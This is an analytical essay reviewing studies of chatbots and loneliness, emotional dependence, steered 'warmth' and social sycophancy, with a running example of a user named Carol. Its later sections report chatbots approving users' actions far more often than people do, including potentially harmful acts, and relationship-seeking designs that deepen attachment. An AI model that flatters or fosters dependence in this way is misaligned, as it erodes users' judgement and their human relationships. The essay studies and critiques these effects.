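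Journalists mostly had the first version of the paper to work from. Fortune (2025) reported that ChatGPT "might be making its most loyal users lonelier", and a later 404 Media article repeated the statement that chatbots at first appeared to mitigate loneliness. Fortune's claim is about heavier use, which is the result that remained after the revision and the one that random assignment supports least.

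### Why heavier users were worse off

The researchers assigned the mode and the conversation type, but participants chose how much to use ChatGPT beyond the five-minute minimum. Whatever led some people to use it for longer could also have made them lonelier.

Suppose Carol had been in the trial and had quarrelled with her sister in the second week. She would be lonelier on day 28 than at the start, and she might have spent fifteen minutes a night telling ChatGPT about the quarrel. The data would show a heavy user with a bad outcome, though the quarrel caused both. Adjusting for her loneliness on day 1 wouldn't help, because the quarrel hadn't happened yet. Other participants may have been lonely from the beginning and used the chatbot more for that reason. For some, the chatbot may have taken up time they would have spent with friends. All of these would produce the same correlation, so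 we can't tell from it how common each one was.

The link with dependence is even harder to interpret. People who depend on a chatbot will use it more, so the two would probably be correlated even if the extra use had no effect on anyone.

The trial also had no group that went without a chatbot, so it couldn't show whether using ChatGPT was better or worse than not using it. If loneliness had fallen in all nine conditions, the cause might have been ChatGPT or something else, such as better weather. PsyPost describes a two-week trial with students that did include such a group. Students who texted an empathetic chatbot every day ended up as lonely as those who wrote a one-sentence journal entry, while those who texted a randomly chosen fellow student became less lonely.

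Researchers have to assign the amount of use to find out its effects. Zhao and colleagues came close to doing so by having people give up AI assistants, and their result is better evidence than anything in the 28-day trial that ordinary use can increase loneliness.

The correlation is still useful for finding people who may be struggling. If someone's use climbs over a month, the company has a reason to check how its chatbot is responding to them, whether the chatbot is causing their problems or they are bringing existing problems to it.

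### From a routine task to a preferred confidant

In *Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence*, Shi and colleagues use the same trial to ask a different question, which is whom people want to talk to about their troubles. Their argument goes roughly as follows:

1. People come upon emotional support while using a chatbot for something else.
2. The support is better than they expected, so they think more highly of the chatbot as a confidant.
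3. The next time something is wrong, they are more inclined to turn to the chatbot and less inclined to turn to a person.
4. The chatbot's steadiness makes it harder to go back to people.
5. They confide in people less. Since confiding is one of the ways in which relationships form and last, their relationships suffer.

They call this path dependence, a term from decision research for the way earlier choices redirect later ones. It happens between people too. Someone who tells a colleague about a divorce and gets a kind response will probably confide in that colleague again, and less in other people.

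Their main evidence is a survey question that participants answered on the first and last days of the trial, about whom they would choose for venting or talking about personal issues:

| Conversation type | Chose AI, day 1 | Chose AI, day 28 | Chose a human, day 1 | Chose a human, day 28 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal | 31.6% | 43.2% | 82.6% | 72.3% |
| Open-ended | 24.9% | 34.4% | 80.5% | 75.1% |
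| Non-personal | 20.2% | 19.0% | 83.1% | 81.6% |

In the personal group, the share choosing a human fell by 10.3 percentage points and the share choosing AI rose by 11.6 points. The non-personal group hardly changed, and both differences between the groups were significant. In the open-ended group, the rise in choosing AI also differed significantly from the change in the non-personal group, but the fall in choosing a human did not (p = 0.15). The researchers assigned the conversation type at random, so comparisons between the groups can support a causal claim, unlike the figures on heavier use.

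The first column shows that 31.6% of the personal group chose AI before the trial had had any effect, compared with 20.2% of the non-personal group. If the three groups were about the same size, chance would produce differences that large less than once in a hundred trials. This may still have been chance, or people who disliked the idea of confiding in a chatbot may have been more likely to quit the personal group, where daily emails told them to do it. The analysis adjusts for people's initial preferences, but it can't correct for such dropout, which would have removed the people whose preference for AI was least likely to grow.

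The personal group was told to talk about personal matters every day, so the trial also doesn't show anyone coming to emotional support by accident. Shi and colleagues conclude that path dependence is a feature of "ordinary exposure", but most people who use ChatGPT aren't prompted to discuss their lives every day. The non-personal group is the closest to Carol in January, when she was only drafting emails to suppliers, and its preferences didn't change. This fits the argument that the personal exchange is what matters, but it doesn't show how often routine work leads to such an exchange. The open-ended group is somewhat better evidence, since 9.6% of its conversations were about emotional support without any instruction to discuss it. But those participants had to fill five minutes every day, and many may have had no task to use them for.

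### Five minutes with a chatbot or a stranger

The evidence that people revise their opinion of chatbots comes from two further experiments in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*. Participants recalled a recent emotional experience and said whether they would rather discuss it with an AI or another participant. The researchers then randomly assigned them one or the other for a five-minute text conversation and told them which it was. The AI was GPT-4o in one experiment and Claude Opus 4.6 in the other.

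After talking to the AI, people rated its emotional support about one point higher on a seven-point scale than they had expected to. Even those who had wanted a human now rated the AI's support as highly as those who had chosen AI did at the outset. When asked whom they would choose next time, 70.1% of those who had talked to an AI picked AI, compared with 45.5% of those who had talked to a human.

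That is a big difference for five minutes, and it looks like strong support for path dependence towards AI. But consider where the two groups started. From the numbers Shi and colleagues give for each combination of choice and partner, 67.7% of the people who went on to talk to an AI had asked for one, as had 62.2% of those who went on to talk to a human. So choosing AI went from 67.7% to 70.1% in one group and from 62.2% to 45.5% in the other. Most of the gap seems to come from people who talked to a stranger and then became more willing to do it again. (The wording of the question changed a little in between, from "another participant" to "a human stranger", so the comparison is approximate.)

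A likely reason is that people had expected the stranger to judge them. Those who chose AI beforehand thought it far less judgemental than a human, and fear of judgement was one of the two best predictors of what people chose. After talking to a human, people rated their partner as 1.23 points less judgemental than they had expected. The human partners weren't especially good at the job. They were other paid participants who wrote about 15 words per message, compared with the AI's 57, and people who had hoped for a human found them less supportive than they had expected.

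Path dependence therefore occurs with both AI and humans, at least over five minutes, and in these experiments it was stronger with humans. This counts against the claim that path dependence is greater with AI than between people. But that claim depends on chatbots being steadier than people, which a five-minute experiment can't test when it always provides a human partner. The 28-day trial doesn't test it either, because it had no group who spent five minutes a day confiding in a person.

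In the experiments, participants rated the AI above a human on empathy and enjoyment only if they had asked for an AI, although an automated check rated its replies equally empathetic whether or not they had asked. People who receive emotional support from a chatbot while using it to write an email haven't asked for that support, so they may be less impressed by it than studies of willing users suggest.

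In the 28-day trial, people were more likely to choose AI at the end if their chatbot had often validated their feelings or expressed empathy or affection. But users who shared more problems were also more likely to choose AI, and a chatbot has more feelings to validate when a user shares more of them, so this correlation doesn't show that a colder chatbot would leave preferences unchanged. To separate the effect of warmth from the effect of sharing, researchers have to vary the chatbot's warmth at random.

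### Saying it and doing it

Even if the shift in the personal group is real and would appear in anyone who talked to ChatGPT about personal matters for a month, it is a shift in answers to a survey question. Shi and colleagues acknowledge in both papers that such answers may not match what people do.

The question let participants tick more than one of "chatbot", "human, online", "human, in-person" and "no preference". On day 28, the shares of the personal group choosing AI and choosing a human add up to 115.5%, so at least 15.5% must have ticked both. Someone who ticked only "human, in-person" on day 1 and added "chatbot" on day 28 contributes to the rise for AI without having turned away from people. Someone who switched from "human, in-person" to "no preference" contributes to the fall for humans, but may be just as happy to talk to people as before. Some participants probably did swap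 people for AI, but the published percentages don't show how many.

The same ambiguity affects *A brief therapeutic conversation with AI*, which reports two experiments with 1,175 people. A single conversation with GPT-4 Turbo about a personal challenge reduced their intention to seek only human therapy. Someone who went from wanting only a therapist to wanting both a therapist and a chatbot would count towards that result. That person might be better off, particularly if the therapist has a three-month waiting list.

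One of the 28-day trial's four outcomes was social interaction with real people, which provides a partial check on behaviour. Fang and colleagues detected no effect of conversation type on it. Over the same four weeks, the personal group became noticeably less likely to name a human as the person they would vent to, but there was no detectable drop in how much they reported seeing people. Preferring a chatbot for some conversations isn't dependence in itself, and the personal group didn't become detectably more dependent on the chatbot than the other groups.

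This doesn't refute the argument. Carol could still have lunch with her sister every Sunday but stop telling her anything that matters, and a questionnaire about social contact wouldn't detect the change. Four weeks may also be too short for a change in preference to affect a friendship, since most people don't have something serious to confide every week. If confiding does decline before contact does, the trial would have ended too early to show the damage.

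Researchers could find out fairly cheaply whether this happens by running the trial again, asking participants each evening whether anything had upset them and whom they had told, and continuing to ask for several months after the assigned conversations stopped. Shi and colleagues call for studies that track whom people turn to. They also want regulation to cover general-purpose assistants as well as companion apps, but the case for including general-purpose assistants is much weaker if people who say they would rather talk to ChatGPT still turn to friends or family.

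## Four weeks with a chatbot made to seek friendship

The 28-day ChatGPT trial did not establish whether a chatbot's warmth has an effect of its own. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) tested this by randomly varying a chatbot's warmth for about 2,000 British adults. The team came from the University of Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies the risks of AI. Their main claim is that over a month, people come to like a friendship-seeking chatbot less while wanting it more.

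### Turning warmth up by degrees

Kirk and colleagues controlled how friendly their chatbot was by changing the model's internal activity rather than writing "be friendly" into its instructions, because a participant can ask an instructed chatbot to be less friendly. When the researchers simulated users who did this, the chatbot's relationship-seeking score fell by about 4 points on a 10-point scale, which would have erased the difference between the groups in an experiment.

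A language model turns text into long lists of numbers and passes them through a stack of layers, each of which revises them. A steering vector is another list of numbers, which engineers add to the model's own at a chosen layer. If the model's list is h and the steering vector is v, the next layer receives h + λv, where λ sets the strength. At λ = 0 the model is unchanged, at 0.5 half the vector is added, and at −1 the whole vector is subtracted, which pushes the model the other way. Anthropic's *Persona vectors* describes a vector of this kind as a pattern of activity that controls a trait, and loosely compares it to the parts of the brain that "light up" in different moods.

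To find v, Kirk and colleagues had three language models write thousands of test cases, each with a reserved reply and a relationship-seeking one, which might joke or claim life experience. The researchers then adjusted only the numbers in v until adding it made the relationship-seeking replies more probable and the reserved ones less probable, while subtracting it did the reverse. For example (with invented figures), if adding v raises the probability of the relationship-seeking reply from 1% to 2% and lowers that of the reserved reply from 1% to 0.5%, the ratio between them shifts fourfold. Training repeatedly changes v to increase this shift.

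The researchers applied the vector to Llama-3.1-70B, an openly available model from Meta, at five strengths (λ = −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1). In a preliminary study with 297 people, perceived warmth rose steadily with λ, and the replies stayed about equally coherent. However, Braun (2026) found in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* that the effects of steering vary between inputs and are unreliable for many behaviours. Some chats in the trial were therefore probably warmer or colder than intended, which would tend to make differences between groups harder to detect.

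In automated tests over a slightly wider range, from λ = −1.5 to 1.5, the vector also raised sycophancy scores from 36.9% to 88.6%. The friendlier versions in the trial were presumably also more sycophantic, and the trial can't separate the effects of friendliness from those of sycophancy.

### Who talked to which chatbot

The main study enrolled 2,028 adults through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. The sample matched the UK census on age, gender and ethnicity. Participants chatted for 5–10 minutes every weekday for four weeks, or 100–200 minutes in total, which is about as much as people in the ChatGPT trial did.

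The researchers randomly assigned each person one of the five strengths, either emotional or political topics, and a chatbot with or without memory. This made 20 groups of about 100 people each. People in the emotional groups picked from 25 topics about health, careers and relationships. Those in the political groups picked from 25 issues such as NHS reform, and the chatbot argued for a policy. A chatbot with memory received summaries of the earlier chats and an instruction to use them.

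About 90% of participants stayed to the final day, and dropout didn't differ detectably between the groups. This is an advantage over the ChatGPT trial, which lost more than half of the people who enrolled. A second study gave 1,506 people from the same pool a single session and surveyed them again a month later. The researchers didn't randomise people between the two studies, so comparisons between the studies are weaker evidence than comparisons within the month-long study.

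For most results, Kirk and colleagues compare the warm models (λ = 0.5 and 1) with the cold ones (λ = −0.5 and −1), leaving out the unmodified model. Part of a six-point gap between the two groups may therefore come from making the cold models colder than usual, so a company should not expect the same gap from making an ordinary chatbot warmer.

### Liking it a little less

After every chat, participants rated how engaging and likeable the chatbot was, from 0 to 100. The warm models led on engagement by 11 points after the first session and by 4 points after the twentieth.

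This sounds as if people got tired of the warm chatbot, and to some extent they did. The process is called habituation, the weakening of a response with repetition. But ratings of the warm models fell by only 0.17 points per session, while ratings of the cold ones rose by 0.19. Between the first session and the twentieth there are 19 steps:

- The warm models lost 19 × 0.17, or about 3.2 points.
- The cold models gained 19 × 0.19, or about 3.6 points.
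- The lead shrank by 6.8 points, from 11 to about 4.

So slightly more than half of the change came from people getting used to the cold chatbot. A decline of three points out of 100 over a month is mild, and the warm models were still ahead at the end.

People rated the warm and cold models about equally helpful throughout the month. They felt 2.5 points better immediately after talking to a warm model than after talking to a cold one, but the boost from warm models faded with repeated conversations.

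### Wanting it a little more

Every Friday, participants rated their agreement with the statement "I feel sad that my conversations with the AI are finished this week". Kirk and colleagues use this rating as the trial's main measure of separation distress and also as their measure of wanting. People who used a warm model scored 6 points higher than people who used a cold one.

Distress rose by about 1.9 points a week overall, and by a further 0.61 points a week for each unit of λ. The warm models average λ = 0.75 and the cold ones −0.75, so the gap between them grew by about 0.9 points a week, or a little under 3 points between the first Friday and the last. Most of the six-point gap was therefore already there after a week.

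Much of the overall rise came in the final week, perhaps because "finished this week" meant a weekend off on the first three Fridays but losing the chatbot on the fourth. People may have minded that more even if they were no more attached than on the second Friday. Researchers could check this by taking the chatbot away from some people after one week and from others after four. The fourth Friday also ended a month of paid work that 93% of participants said they had enjoyed, so some of the sadness may have been about the study ending. That could explain why distress rose even among people with a cold chatbot, but it's harder to see why it would rise faster with a warm one.

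Sadness is also an imperfect measure of how much someone wants to keep using a chatbot. Someone can be sad to finish a novel and have no urge to read it again. A Harvard summary of work by Julian De Freitas, who studies AI companions, lists distress as only one of four signs of attachment. Another is staying close to whoever or whatever one is attached to. Normally one would look at whether people come back, but the researchers paid participants to do so.

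Two other measures better capture a drive to seek out the chatbot. People with a warm model scored 2.7 points higher on reliance, which combined wishing they could talk to the chatbot between sessions with acting on what it had told them. They also rated themselves 5.8 points more likely to seek AI for companionship, emotional support or social interaction in future, after adjustment for their initial ratings. In the single-session study, warmth had no detectable effect on that intention a month later. The four-week result on intention is probably the trial's best evidence on wanting, although it comes from a survey question.

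Because the researchers randomised both warmth and topic, their effects can be compared directly:

| Outcome | Warm minus cold | Emotional minus political |
|---|---|---|
| Engaging (0–100) | +5.4 | +0.6 (not significant) |
| Likeable (0–100) | +7.4 | +2.1 |
| Helpful (0–100) | +0.2 (not significant) | −4.3 |
| More like a friend than a tool (0–100) | +14.5 | +5.7 |
| Likely to seek AI companionship (0–100) | +5.8 | +7.5 |

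Warmth did more than talking about personal matters to make the chatbot likeable and friend-like. But talking about personal matters did at least as much as warmth to make people expect to seek AI companionship again, even though they found those chats less helpful than arguments about policy. This fits the ChatGPT trial, in which people assigned to discuss personal matters became more likely to name AI as a confidant. The two trials used different models, countries and questions, which makes their agreement somewhat more convincing. The results also suggest that a colder ChatGPT wouldn't have entirely prevented Carol's habit of taking her troubles to it.

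Kirk and colleagues suggest that demand for AI companionship may reinforce itself, which is close to what Shi and colleagues call path dependence. They base this on their finding that people who felt more separation distress also expected to seek more AI companionship. But people who were already fond of chatbots might well report more of both.

### Forty-four per cent said goodbye

The trial ended with the goodbye test, in which participants could either have one last chat before the servers shut down or finish immediately for the same pay. Of the people who had chatted for a month, 44% stayed to say goodbye. They had much higher separation distress than those who left (65.6 against 35.9), so the choice seems to reflect feelings about the chatbot as well as politeness.

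It is less clear that warmth caused people to say goodbye. The rate was highest for moderately warm models, but it was also raised at the coldest setting, and the overall difference between warm and cold models wasn't significant. Perhaps some people with the coldest chatbot were curious whether it would become friendlier when they left. If so, some were disappointed, as 15.8% of those who said goodbye to it felt more negative towards it afterwards, compared with 2.0–3.5% at the other settings.

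People were about 1.6 times as likely to say goodbye to the chatbot after a month as after a single session. Kirk and colleagues write that they were twice as likely, but their figure of 2.02 is an odds ratio. The 44% chance after a month is odds of 0.79. Dividing by 2.02 gives odds of 0.39, or a chance of about 28% after a single session. If more than a quarter of people say goodbye to a chatbot they met less than an hour ago, a good deal of the 44% is probably politeness or curiosity. The rest may be attachment, or may reflect differences between people who join a month-long study and people who join a short one.

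### Moderate warmth had the largest effect

Engagement, attachment and the intention to seek AI companionship all peaked at λ = 0.5 and were lower at λ = 1. Kirk and colleagues compare this to the uncanny valley, the discomfort people feel at a robot that looks almost human. A chatbot that talks about its childhood may put people off in the same way. The peak at a middle setting differs from substance addiction, in which a larger dose usually means more dependence.

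The location of the peak is approximate because the trial tested no values between 0 and 0.5 or between 0.5 and 1, and the curve through the five points is a fitted polynomial. The true maximum could be at 0.3 or 0.7.

The curve implies that a developer who turned up the warmth until users stopped liking it more would end up near the setting that produced the most attachment, even without intending to. To see where existing products fell on the curve, Kirk and colleagues gave 100 prompts to each of 100 models released between 2023 and 2025, and had another model grade how relationship-seeking the replies were. Scores rose by 0.95 points a year on a ten-point scale. The median model from 2025 matched Llama at λ = 0.27, which is warmer than the unmodified Llama but slightly less warm than the setting at the peak.

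That trend shouldn't be extrapolated very far, because the grades came from single replies to test prompts, many of them written to elicit this behaviour, and companies can change course. Kaffee, Pistilli and Jernite (2026) used *INTIMA*, a test of companionship behaviour, and found that OpenAI's GPT5-mini kept firmer boundaries than its earlier o4-mini. Users complained that GPT5-mini was colder.

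### One extra person in 23

Kirk and colleagues also looked for people whose liking and wanting moved in opposite directions, in case the averages hid a small group of them. They fitted one trend line to each person's ratings of the chatbot (liking) and another to each person's Friday sadness (wanting), then sorted people by whether each line went up or down. For 23.0% of participants, liking fell while wanting rose, which the researchers call a signal of "dependency formation".

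Warm models made this profile more common. The published odds ratio of 1.28 implies a rise from about 21% of people with a cold model to about 25% with a warm one. Epidemiologists often convert a difference like this into a number needed to harm, which is how many people have to be exposed for one more to be affected:

number needed to harm = 1 / (risk if exposed − risk if not exposed)

The risk differed by 4.35 percentage points, so for every 23 people who got a warm model instead of a cold one, one more had the profile. Emotional topics also added one person in every 23. Warmth and emotional topics together, compared with a cold model and politics, added one in every 11, a rise from roughly 18% to 27%.

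Very small changes are enough to give someone this profile, so the figure of one in 11 is less alarming than it would be if the profile meant dependence. Suppose Carol rates the chatbot 82 in the first week and 80 in the last, while her Friday sadness rises from 10 to 13. She has the profile, even though she still likes the chatbot a great deal and barely minds when it stops. People are sorted only by whether each trend goes up or down, so noise would put people in all four groups even if nobody's feelings had changed. If the two trends were independent and equally likely to go up or down, each group would hold 25% of people.

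Wanting rose for more than half of participants, so an even split isn't quite the right comparison. Adding up the published groups, wanting rose for 68.2% of people and liking fell for 41.1%. If the two were unrelated, 0.682 × 0.411, or about 28%, would have shown both. The same calculation for the other groups gives:

| Profile | Observed | Expected if liking and wanting were unrelated |
|---|---|---|
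| Both rising | 45.2% | 40% |
| Both falling | 18.1% | 13% |
| Liking rising, wanting falling | 13.8% | 19% |
| Liking falling, wanting rising | 23.0% | 28% |

Liking and wanting therefore diverged less often than they would have by chance. Mood may explain some of this, since a good final week could raise all of a person's ratings. These figures show little sign of a distinct group of people becoming dependent.

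The comparison between warm and cold models still holds despite this objection, because noise should affect both equally, but it supports a more modest conclusion. Warm models shifted the average trend slightly down for liking and slightly up for wanting, and a small shift will push some nearly flat trends across zero. The "one extra person" may be someone like Carol, with her 82 and 80. The evidence for the shift isn't strong either (p = 0.025 in a one-sided test). Kirk and colleagues call this analysis exploratory, and they supplemented it with tests that use the size of the trends, which is better than sorting them by direction.

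### No change in health, and little from memory

Participants filled in standard questionnaires on depression, anxiety, wellbeing, loneliness and social connection before and after the month. Warmth made no detectable difference to emotional health (0.00 standard deviations, 95% interval −0.05 to 0.05) or social health (0.04, −0.02 to 0.10). An effect larger than a tenth of a standard deviation is therefore unlikely, at least at ten minutes a day. The extra sadness on Fridays didn't come with any measurable loss of wellbeing.

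It didn't come with any measurable gain either, and Kirk and colleagues' argument relies on this. They point out that excitement also fades in a good marriage while attachment deepens, so fading excitement isn't a bad sign by itself. They worry that the chatbot offered nothing to make up for it. A month is a short time to judge that, but benefits can appear sooner. In the two-week trial with students, texting a randomly chosen fellow student reduced loneliness.

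People who discussed personal matters ended the month with slightly worse emotional health than people who discussed politics (−0.06 standard deviations). Kirk and colleagues suggest that the emotional chats did no direct harm but lacked a benefit that the political chats had, because people in the emotional groups ended with about the same emotional health as the single-session participants, while the political groups did better. That interpretation depends on comparing two studies whose participants weren't randomly assigned between them. If taking part for a month cheered people up, for instance because they were paid, the emotional chats may have cancelled some of the gain.

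Giving the chatbot memory made little difference. Participants could tell whether their chatbot had it. When asked on a 0–100 scale whether it seemed to remember previous chats, those whose chatbot had memory answered 83.6 on average, and the rest answered 33.0. But memory had no effect on how engaging or likeable people found the chatbot, or on their health, and it made the chatbot seem only slightly more like a friend (by 3 points). One reason may be that warmth makes people feel known. Even among people whose chatbot remembered nothing, warm models seemed 13 points more personalised than cold ones. This is some evidence against Shi and colleagues' proposal to limit memory in supportive chats, though four weeks of summaries are far less than the years of history that some users build up.

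### Other trials and the question of displacement

Nobody seems to have repeated the experiment yet, and there is no direct published reply to it. A related paper, *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), describes a preregistered 21-day trial in which 183 people either chatted daily with an AI companion or played word games. Four weeks after the trial ended, the word games had proved more habit-forming. Kirk and colleagues had no such comparison, so their trial can't show whether people would have been just as sad to lose another daily activity, such as a crossword.

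*Invisible Impact of Empathy on Behavioral Change* (2026) describes a six-week trial of chatbots that coached people to be more active. People trusted the empathetic version more than the one without empathy, but it may have relieved their stress slightly less (p = 0.089). The trial was small, and 18 people dropped out, so this is at most a hint that people can warm to a chatbot without benefiting more from it.

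Some users of companion apps lose interest once they have what they wanted. *Intimate Strangers by Design* (2026) found people who cut back after regaining their confidence or feeling steadier. In a four-week study with a fixed schedule, they would have had to keep chatting.

Kirk and colleagues think any harm is more likely to come from what the conversations displace than from the conversations themselves. Their trial is a poor test of this, because ten minutes a day may not displace anything. *Living with AI Companions* (2026), which followed Character.AI users for about a year, links sustained companionship to less contact with people and, through that, to lower wellbeing.

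### What a first impression is worth

Kirk and colleagues conclude that preference training, which usually depends on ratings of a single exchange, measures a warm chatbot when it looks best. The warm chatbot's lead in engagement was 11 points in the first session but 4 after a month, so a developer who relied on the first session would overestimate the later lead by a factor of almost three.

This is a good argument against trusting first impressions, but it has limits. The warm models still led at the twentieth session, so a developer who waited a month for ratings would still choose a warm one, though less strongly. Professional raters also differ from participants meeting a chatbot for the first time, because they compare answers all day and may have stopped noticing the charm.

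Kirk and colleagues are encouraged that people grew to like the colder models, since it means a more businesslike chatbot could win users over. But people in the trial had 20 paid sessions to change their minds about a cold chatbot. Outside the trial, someone who finds a chatbot dull can switch to another the next day. One version of the paper acknowledges that it's unclear whether the colder models would keep real users. As long as that is in doubt, companies have a reason to care about the first session, even if they know the twentieth will be different.

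## Advice that always takes the user's side

Making a chatbot warmer also tends to make it more sycophantic, so the four-week trial couldn't show what approval does by itself. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) varied approval separately from tone in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, published in *Science* in March. The paper reports three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. An earlier version, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), covers two of the experiments, with 1,604 people, and gives more detail on the methods.

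The prosocial outcome they measured was willingness to repair a conflict, for example by apologising.

### Counting approvals

Many tests of sycophancy check whether a chatbot gives up the truth to please someone. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) uses a test that counts how often a model drops a correct answer when the user objects. That doesn't work for a family quarrel, where there is no correct answer to check against. A chatbot can also flatter someone by contradicting them. If Carol writes that she thinks she did something wrong, and the chatbot replies that she did what was right for her, it has disagreed with her and taken her side. Cheng and colleagues call this social sycophancy, meaning excessive approval of the user's actions, views or self-image.

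They measured how often a model endorses what the user did:

endorsement rate = approving replies / (approving replies + disapproving replies)

They gave 11 models, including GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 3.7, three sets of prompts:

| Prompts | People's endorsement rate | Models' average rate |
|---|---|---|
| 3,027 requests for personal advice | 39% | 48% "more" than people |
| 2,000 Reddit posts whose authors readers had judged to be in the wrong | 0% | 51% |
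| 6,560 statements about potentially harmful acts, such as lying or forging a signature | not given | 47% |

The paper's headline figure is that models endorse users' actions 49% more often than people do. This is probably a difference in percentage points rather than a relative increase, since the paper's chart labels each model with its difference from the human rate. On the advice questions, that would put the average model at about 87% (the human rate of 39% plus 48 points), whereas a relative increase would put it at 58%.

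The rate also leaves out most replies, because they neither clearly approve nor clearly disapprove. For the median model, only 885 of the 3,027 advice replies counted. The rate therefore shows how often chatbots approve when they take a side, but not how often they take one. When Cheng and colleagues counted in other ways, the models still endorsed users' actions much more often than people did.

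The Reddit posts come from a forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they were "the asshole". One person had left rubbish hanging from a tree in a park without bins. According to The Decoder, the top human reply explained that when there are no bins, you take your rubbish home, while GPT-4o called the person's intention to clean up "commendable".

The 51% for these posts is hard to interpret. The researchers picked only posts in which readers had blamed the poster, so the human rate is zero by design. The models had to give one of two verdicts, so random guessing would have cleared the poster half the time. A better test gives the model the same conflict twice, told once by each party, and counts how often it clears both. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) used 1,000 such pairs. Random guessing would clear both parties in 25% of pairs,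 so a model that does so far more often is siding with whoever is talking.

### One quarrel, two replies

Suppose Carol's quarrel with her sister began when Carol, who had promised to look after her sister's children that day, cancelled in the morning because of a deadline. Her sister missed a shift and sent an angry message. Carol tells the chatbot that she had no choice and that the message was an overreaction.

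An approving chatbot tells Carol that work sometimes has to come first and that she didn't deserve to be spoken to like that. Both may be true, but the chatbot treats her sister only as the sender of a rude message. When Carol mentions that her sister lost a day's pay, the chatbot answers that Carol can't be responsible for everyone else's arrangements. The text message they draft together explains the deadline and asks her sister to be more understanding.

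A disapproving chatbot replies that cancelling on the day left the user's sister no time to find anyone else. It asks what that morning was like for her sister, and the conversation turns mainly to the pay her sister lost. In the message they draft, the user apologizes and offers to make up the money.

Both chatbots have heard only Carol's account, but they differ in whether their replies make her think about her sister's morning. In the live chats that Cheng and colleagues ran, the approving chatbot mentioned the other person's perspective in fewer than 10% of its messages, and the disapproving one mentioned it much more often. The researchers suggest this is why approval makes people less willing to make amends, but they can't be sure because the two chatbots also gave opposite verdicts. Users didn't seem to notice the omission, and described the approving chatbot as objective or fair about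 as often as the disapproving one.

### Surer of being right, less ready to make amends

In two of the experiments, about 800 people each imagined themselves in a dilemma from the Reddit forum and read an approving or disapproving reply. In the other, 800 people recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it with GPT-4o for eight rounds. The researchers had told the model to treat the user's actions either as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" or as the opposite. Afterwards, everyone rated how right they had been and whether they should apologise, try to make things better, or change something about themselves.

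| Approving compared with disapproving | Imagined dilemma, varying tone | Imagined dilemma, varying the stated source | Real conflict, live chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sense of being right | +62% | +43% | +25% |
| Willingness to make amends | −28% | −21% | −10% |

The effects were smallest for real conflicts, perhaps because people know more about their own quarrels than about one they have just read about. In the live chats, willingness to make amends was 0.49 points lower on the 7-point scale with the approving chatbot than with the disapproving one. If that is a 10% drop, the averages were roughly 4.4 and 4.9. So even people whose chatbot had backed them throughout leaned slightly towards making amends, on average.

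Participants who imagined a dilemma also wrote a message to the other person. Of those who had read a disapproving reply, 75% apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read an approving one. Writing a message is closer to actual behaviour than giving a rating, though nobody sent the messages.

Neither a friendly tone nor being told that a person had written the reply made a detectable difference to how right people felt or how willing they were to make amends. This suggests that a chatbot could be kind to Carol without making her less likely to apologise, as long as it didn't tell her she had done nothing wrong.

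The main weakness of the experiments is that they had no neutral chatbot. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge this and explain that people often read neutral replies as approval. The 10% is therefore the gap between a supportive chatbot and a critical one, and some of it may come from the critical chatbot making people more apologetic. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, compared sycophantic and neutral chatbots in a study of 1,099 people. After one conversation about a conflict, people who used the sycophantic chatbot didn't blame the other person more than people who used the neutral one, and they were no worse at taking that person's perspective. Neither outcome is the same as willingness to apologise, but the result makes it more likely that the critical chatbot accounts for a good part of the gap.

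It is also unclear who was in the wrong in the live chats, because the researchers deliberately asked about ambiguous disputes. If Carol's sister had started the quarrel, a chatbot that made Carol less eager to apologise or change herself might have helped her. The imagined dilemmas are better evidence of harm, since readers had already blamed the person whose role the participants played.

### The proposed cycle

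People preferred the approving chatbot. In the live chats they rated its replies 9% higher in quality, trusted its competence 8% more and its morals 9% more, and were 13% likelier to say they would use it again. Cheng and colleagues argue that this preference could feed on itself:

1. *Approval earns higher ratings.* They tested this, and it held in all three experiments.
2. *Users who feel approved of come back.* They tested only whether people said they would, after a single reply or conversation.
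3. *Companies train models on users' ratings.* They didn't test this, but OpenAI has described doing it.
4. *Training on ratings makes the next model more approving.* They didn't test this either. The best-known case is an OpenAI update from April 2025.
5. *The more approving model earns still higher ratings, and the cycle repeats.* Their experiments don't test this, since they had only two levels of approval, and a later experiment points the other way.

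Denton, Davani and colleagues (2026) also warn in *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI* that ratings of a single exchange miss harms that build up over months. Their paper synthesizes other people's findings and includes no new test of the cycle.

### Three weeks of agreement

Saying that one would use a chatbot again is weak evidence of dependence. To study longer-term effects, Ibrahim and colleagues randomly assigned 1,364 US adults to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to no chatbot. Those with a chatbot had 12 conversations over three weeks about personal matters, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep. The researchers chose topics on which the user might be acting unwisely, so that approval could cause harm. All three chatbots ran on GPT-4o, which tends to approve of what users say, so the researchers added a second step to remove validating language from the neutral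 version's replies.

By the end of the study, people who used the sycophantic chatbot were nearly as inclined to ask it for personal advice as to ask friends and family. The gap was 0.37 points smaller on a 7-point scale than for people who used the neutral chatbot. Users of the sycophantic chatbot were also slightly less satisfied with their social lives (5.51 versus 5.70), although they spent no less time with other people.

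Ibrahim and colleagues attribute the lower satisfaction to a contrast with the chatbot. People who used the neutral chatbot felt 0.56 points more understood by other people than by the chatbot, compared with 0.13 points for those who used the sycophantic one. A separate experiment supports this explanation, finding that after a single sycophantic chat, people expected it to take more effort to make a friend or relative understand the same problem. For Carol, phoning her sister would start to seem like hard work even if her sister hadn't changed.

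These effects are small, at about a fifth of a standard deviation, and the analysis of social satisfaction was exploratory. The group without a chatbot didn't fill in the weekly surveys, so it's unclear whether the sycophantic chatbot lowered satisfaction or the neutral one raised it. The shift in whom people would ask for advice appeared early and then persisted, which looks more like a quick change of opinion than a habit that strengthens with every visit. But people felt increasingly understood by the sycophantic chatbot, whereas ratings of the warm chatbot in the four-week trial fell slightly.

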